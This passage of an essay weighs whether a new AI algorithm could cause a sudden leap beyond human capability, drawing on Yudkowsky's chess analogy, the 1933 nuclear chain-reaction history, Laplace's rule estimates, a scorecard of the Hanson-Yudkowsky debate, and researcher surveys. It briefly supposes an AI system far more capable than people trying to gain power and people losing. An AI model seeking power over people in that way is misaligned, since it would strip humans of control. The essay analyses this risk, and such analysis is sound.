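In his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky argues that people can foresee some things about a mind better than their own. He imagines the chess champion Garry Kasparov playing Mr G, a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell them apart and would guess the same move for both in any position, but he still expects Kasparov to win. Similarly, if a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city, he cannot predict a single turn, but he can predict that they will get there.

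Arbital, a reference site on AI safety, makes the point more exactly with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Before each move in a game against Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Kasparov, an observer writes down how likely every legal move seems. RandomBlue picks its moves at random with those probabilities. The observer therefore has the same expectations about each program's next move, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. The observer would also conclude that an odd move by Deep Blue probably means it has found an advantage, while an odd move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

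So people can predict a result without predicting the steps that lead to it, and Vinge's wall cannot be completely opaque. But they need to know something about the player. Yudkowsky knows what Kasparov wants and that he is good at getting it. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay compares this to a thermostat, which lets people predict a room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on. The commenter adds that Kasparov's record lets people trust him to win without understanding how he does it.

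An undiscovered method has no record, like an unknown player entering a tournament. Suppose the player is equally likely to be 400 Elo points stronger than the opponent or 400 points weaker. By the rating formula given earlier, the player's expected score is 91% in the first case and 9% in the second, or 50% overall. An observer would need evidence that the player is strong before being confident of a win, and the chess argument does not provide any.

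How much greater skill helps also depends on the game. Arbital notes that superhuman play is impossible in a domain so simple that people already know the best moves. In noughts and crosses, for example, a careful child can draw against any computer. A stronger player may also lose if it starts with fewer resources, as a chess master might when playing without a queen. In step 5 of the claim, people's control of electricity and chips could give them this kind of advantage.

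The chess reply therefore supports the claim that if a new AI system were far more capable than people at gaining power and tried to gain it, people should expect to lose even if they could not say how. Steps 1 to 3 concern whether such a system will exist and how suddenly it would appear, so a person can accept everything Yudkowsky says about Kasparov and still doubt all three steps.

### What physicists knew in 1933

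Participants in this debate often tell the story of Ernest Rutherford and Leo Szilard to show how soon a discovery can follow an expert's confident denial. On 11 September 1933 Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in *The Times*. In the usual version, he thought of the nuclear chain reaction the day after the speech, while waiting at a traffic light.

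The story is partly true. The traffic light account comes from Szilard's recollections many years later, and the exact day is uncertain. His 1934 patent applications are firmer evidence that he had the idea early. He reasoned that the process could multiply if an element absorbed one neutron and released two, but he did not know of any such element. Chemists in Berlin did not split uranium until December 1938. In 1939 Szilard helped to show that splitting uranium releases extra neutrons, and he later worked with the physicist Enrico Fermi to design the first reactor, which ran in 1942. Szilard had part of the answer within months at most, but the rest took about nine years and the work of many people.

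Rutherford's statement was also more reasonable than it sounds, because he was right about the method his laboratory had used. Experimenters there had split atoms by firing protons at them, but so few protons hit a nucleus that the process used far more energy than it released. The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford was privately less sure about the future, and that he had advised a senior British defence official to keep an eye on the subject.

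The most useful part of this history for forecasters came thirty years earlier, in 1903, when Rutherford and the chemist Frederick Soddy calculated that radioactive change releases at least 20,000 times as much energy as any chemical change, and perhaps a million times as much. H. G. Wells put atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, and Szilard had read it. Physicists therefore knew roughly how large the effect could be long before they knew how to produce it or when that would happen.

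A forecast about a discovery has at least three parts, and people can be ignorant of one without being ignorant of the others.

| Discovery | What it consists of | When it will come | How much difference it can make |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trillionth digit of π, in 1990 | Unknown | Roughly predictable | Almost none |
| Nuclear power, in 1933 | Partly unknown | Unknown | Known to be enormous if it worked |
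| A much better learning algorithm, today | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Popper's argument applies directly only to the first of these parts. Deutsch's forecaster in 1900 lacked all three, but by 1904 that was no longer true. For AI, the human brain shows that a machine can reach human ability on little power, and experiments show how much some past algorithms gained. Neither gives an upper limit on a new algorithm's gains or a reason to expect them to be large.

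### Why ignorance does not favour either side

Uncertainty about a breakthrough is a poor reason not to prepare for it, though people sometimes treat it as one. Nobody could describe a nuclear chain reaction in early 1933, and a government that had asked for a working design before paying attention would have waited too long. Noah's notes gives an earlier example. In 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson said that the most important laws of physics had already been discovered, and that new discoveries were extremely unlikely ever to replace them. Quantum theory and relativity followed within about a decade.

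The same ignorance undermines confident alarm just as much. Someone who cannot describe the method cannot know that it will run on a small computer, that its first version will be superhuman, or that rivals will be unable to copy it. Byrnes gives reasons for several of these claims, but the fact that the future is unknowable is not itself a reason to believe them.

Not knowing whether a discovery will be made doesn't give it a 50% chance. Most imaginable discoveries are never made, so a forecaster who gave each one even odds would usually be too high. Vinge imagined analysts in 2050 explaining why superhuman intelligence was obviously never going to come. If it does come, other analysts will presumably say that was obvious too. Either group could find plenty of support in what people know today, so a good story about why a breakthrough must or cannot happen is weak evidence by itself.

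### A chance for the next ten years

One way to turn a lack of events into a number is Laplace's rule of succession, which appeared earlier as a way to predict coin flips. After *N* failures and no successes, it gives the next trial a chance of success of 1/(*N* + 2). AI got its name in connection with a summer workshop in 1956, so suppose that seventy years have passed without a jump of the kind in question. The chance of getting through next year without one is then 71/72, through the year after that 72/73, and so on. Over ten years, the chance of no jump is

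71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81,

because every other number cancels. The chance of at least one jump is 10/81, or about 12%. In general, with *n* uneventful trials in the past and *k* more to come, the chance is

*k* / (*n* + *k* + 1).

The rule can also count research effort instead of years, since discoveries come from work and many more people work on AI now than in 1956. If the next ten years contain as much research effort as all the past, and each period counts as 70 units, the rule gives a probability of 70/141, or about 50%. This assumption is not extreme, because when effort grows steadily at about 7% a year, each decade contains as much of it as all earlier decades combined.

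| What counts as a trial | Trials so far | Trials in the next ten years | Chance of a jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year | 70 | 10 | 12% |
| A fixed amount of research effort | 70 | 70 | 50% |
| A fixed amount of training compute | 70 | About 94 million | Over 99.99% |

The last row assumes that training compute keeps growing 4.1-fold a year, which makes it more than a million times larger after ten years. The row shows that the calculation can produce almost any answer.

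The answer depends on the unit because the rule assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success. Counting years assumes that a discovery was as likely in 1960 as it is today. Counting training compute assumes that a million times as much computing makes a discovery roughly a million times as likely in any given year, at least while the chance is small. The past record can't show which unit is better, because it contains no jumps whichever unit is used, so a forecaster has to choose based on a theory of how discoveries happen. Compute is the more sensible unit if new ideas mostly need larger experiments. If they need a few people with unusual insight, a better unit might be the number of such people working outside the current approach, which has probably grown much more slowly than the industry. If ideas also get harder to find, each later unit of effort should count for less.

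The 12% also depends on whether the transformer counts as such a jump. If it does, the rule takes one success and 69 failures, and the estimate rises to about 23%. Laplace's rule also starts from the assumption that every possible rate of discovery is equally likely, even though most technologies have improved without large jumps. Using AI Impacts' historical rate of 0.1% a year instead would give only about 1% for the decade.

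These numbers estimate the chance of a jump, not the chance that AI will suddenly go beyond human reach, which would take more than a jump. They also don't refute Deutsch, who would say that a formula can't replace an explanation. But two people who get 12% and 50% learn that they disagree about what produces discoveries, and they can look for evidence about that.

### How the debaters' predictions turned out

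Past forecasts are another kind of evidence. Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate was mostly about events that have not happened yet, but they also disagreed about several matters that people can now check. One was whole brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain in detail and running a copy on a computer.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc, with its hand-written facts, a good route to AI? | No | Yes, it was promising | Systems that learn from data have far surpassed it |
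| Would AI or brain emulation come first? | AI | Emulation was slightly more likely | AI is much closer |
| Could AI developers easily reuse each other's improvements? | No, their designs were too different | Yes, once designs became more standard | Most leading systems use transformers, and methods spread quickly |
| Would progress depend mainly on better algorithms? | Yes | No, also on large amounts of knowledge and computing | Developers have used enormous amounts of both |

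Each man did well on two of these questions. Hanson was better at foreseeing how the industry would work, and Yudkowsky at judging which approaches would fail. The answer to the third question is less clear than it looks in the table, because developers still have no simple way to transfer what one language model has learned directly into another with a different design. They usually train one on the other's output. Yudkowsky had expected even two AIs with the same architecture to form their ideas in effectively different languages.

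The question about computing matters most for this subject. Yudkowsky estimated that, with the best possible program, a mind about as capable as a person's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, and perhaps on one from 1996. Nobody has found such a program or shown that it does not exist. In the years after his estimate, nearly every advance used more hardware. This discredited the expectation that researchers would soon build such a mind with little hardware, but it did not test the claim, which Byrnes also makes, that a much more efficient method is possible.

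Some other disagreements are too vague to score. Yudkowsky thought that perhaps ten insights, or even one or two, separated the AI of the time from human level, while Hanson expected thousands of small ones. Neither man said what would count as an insight, so Yudkowsky could point to the short recipe of language models, and Hanson to the years that large teams spend on data and engineering.

*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is more critical of Yudkowsky. Its author read old papers, blog posts and mailing lists, and came to think that his record was worse than they had realised, because a dramatic and confident belief about technology had guided his work at each stage. This is one reader's impression, but it is a good reason not to accept a forecast of a breakthrough on Yudkowsky's authority.

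The debate book has more than 700 pages but few predictions that anyone can now check. The successful ones were mostly about general tendencies. Hanson, for example, expected AI designs to converge because the designs of earlier technologies had. Neither man argued that a large network trained to predict the next word would become the leading general AI system. Popper would have expected roughly this result, since convergence is a familiar pattern, whereas the language model was a new discovery.

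### What surveys ask

Surveys can show whether the claim is unusual among researchers, though the survey questions rarely match it. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published the report of its *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, which included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Of the respondents, 76% said it was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI.

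Most of these respondents therefore thought that something was missing, as step 1 requires. But they were not asked whether the missing part was one algorithm or many improvements, or whether finding it would cause sudden progress. They may also have disagreed about what "current approaches" included. The first products with models trained to reason through rewards for correct answers had come out only a few months earlier, so some respondents could have counted that method as current and others as new.

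*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey that AI Impacts ran in late 2023 of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Only about 300 of them received the question about sudden progress. They read an argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. About 29% thought the argument was likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 24% gave it about an even chance, and 47% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely.

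This is a substantial minority, so the idea is clearly not fringe among researchers. However, the question describes AI speeding up research, which could happen without any great discovery. Someone who expects a single new algorithm to cause a leap could give the same answer as someone who expects language models to improve themselves.

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked a panel of more than 300 experts to compare three scenarios for 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI can do years of research in days or weeks and outperform any human software engineer. On average, the experts expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that this scenario came closest to reality. The question was about how far AI will have come by 2030, so it also leaves open whether progress arrives in one step or many.

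Together, the surveys suggest that many researchers think current methods are insufficient and that fewer expect an explosive acceleration. None measures how many people believe both that a key algorithm is missing and that its discovery would cause a sudden leap. Machine learning experts also have no special record of predicting when new ideas will arrive, and all three surveys came before the advances of 2026.

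### Who is looking for a successor

Several well-known researchers have started companies because they think language models lack something important. Each describes the missing part differently.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta to found what became AMI Labs. He argues that a system cannot understand the world by predicting words. His alternative learns from video and other sensory data and predicts a simplified description of what will happen next instead of every detail. He compares this to how people know a cup will fall off a table without imagining each splinter.

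David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and Richard Sutton argue that systems which learn mostly from human text will struggle to go beyond what people know. They want AI agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions over months or years. This would extend AlphaGo Zero's approach to the real world, where a system cannot play millions of quick games and has no clear score.

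Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and started Safe Superintelligence in 2024. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he said that current models generalise much worse than people, meaning that they need far more examples and cope less well with unfamiliar problems. He thought the field was returning to an age of research after several years in which companies mostly made existing systems larger. He guessed that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

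Chollet has argued that an intelligence explosion is impossible, but in 2025 he co-founded a laboratory called Ndea. It aims to combine deep learning with program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that fits a few examples. He hopes this will let machines learn new tasks from as little data as people need.

These founders need investors and staff, which gives them a reason to say that the industry has overlooked something. They also know the methods they are criticising well, and LeCun and Sutskever helped create them. But a convincing account of language models' weaknesses does not show how much better a replacement would be, and none of these proposals includes a measured compute multiplier for general intelligence.

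Researchers' descriptions of such work can also make it hard for others to judge the risk. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes writes that almost everyone he can think of who is trying to replace language models with something more powerful describes the work in safety-sounding terms, such as "controllability" or "robustness". He thinks most of them are sincere but mistaken.

Because several well-funded groups are searching publicly, a discovery is less likely to surprise everyone. It is also more likely that somebody succeeds and that others have the skills to copy the result. But the founders are pursuing four different ideas, so a group that finds the right one may not have close rivals. The others would have talented staff and plenty of chips but might still need months to understand what they had missed.
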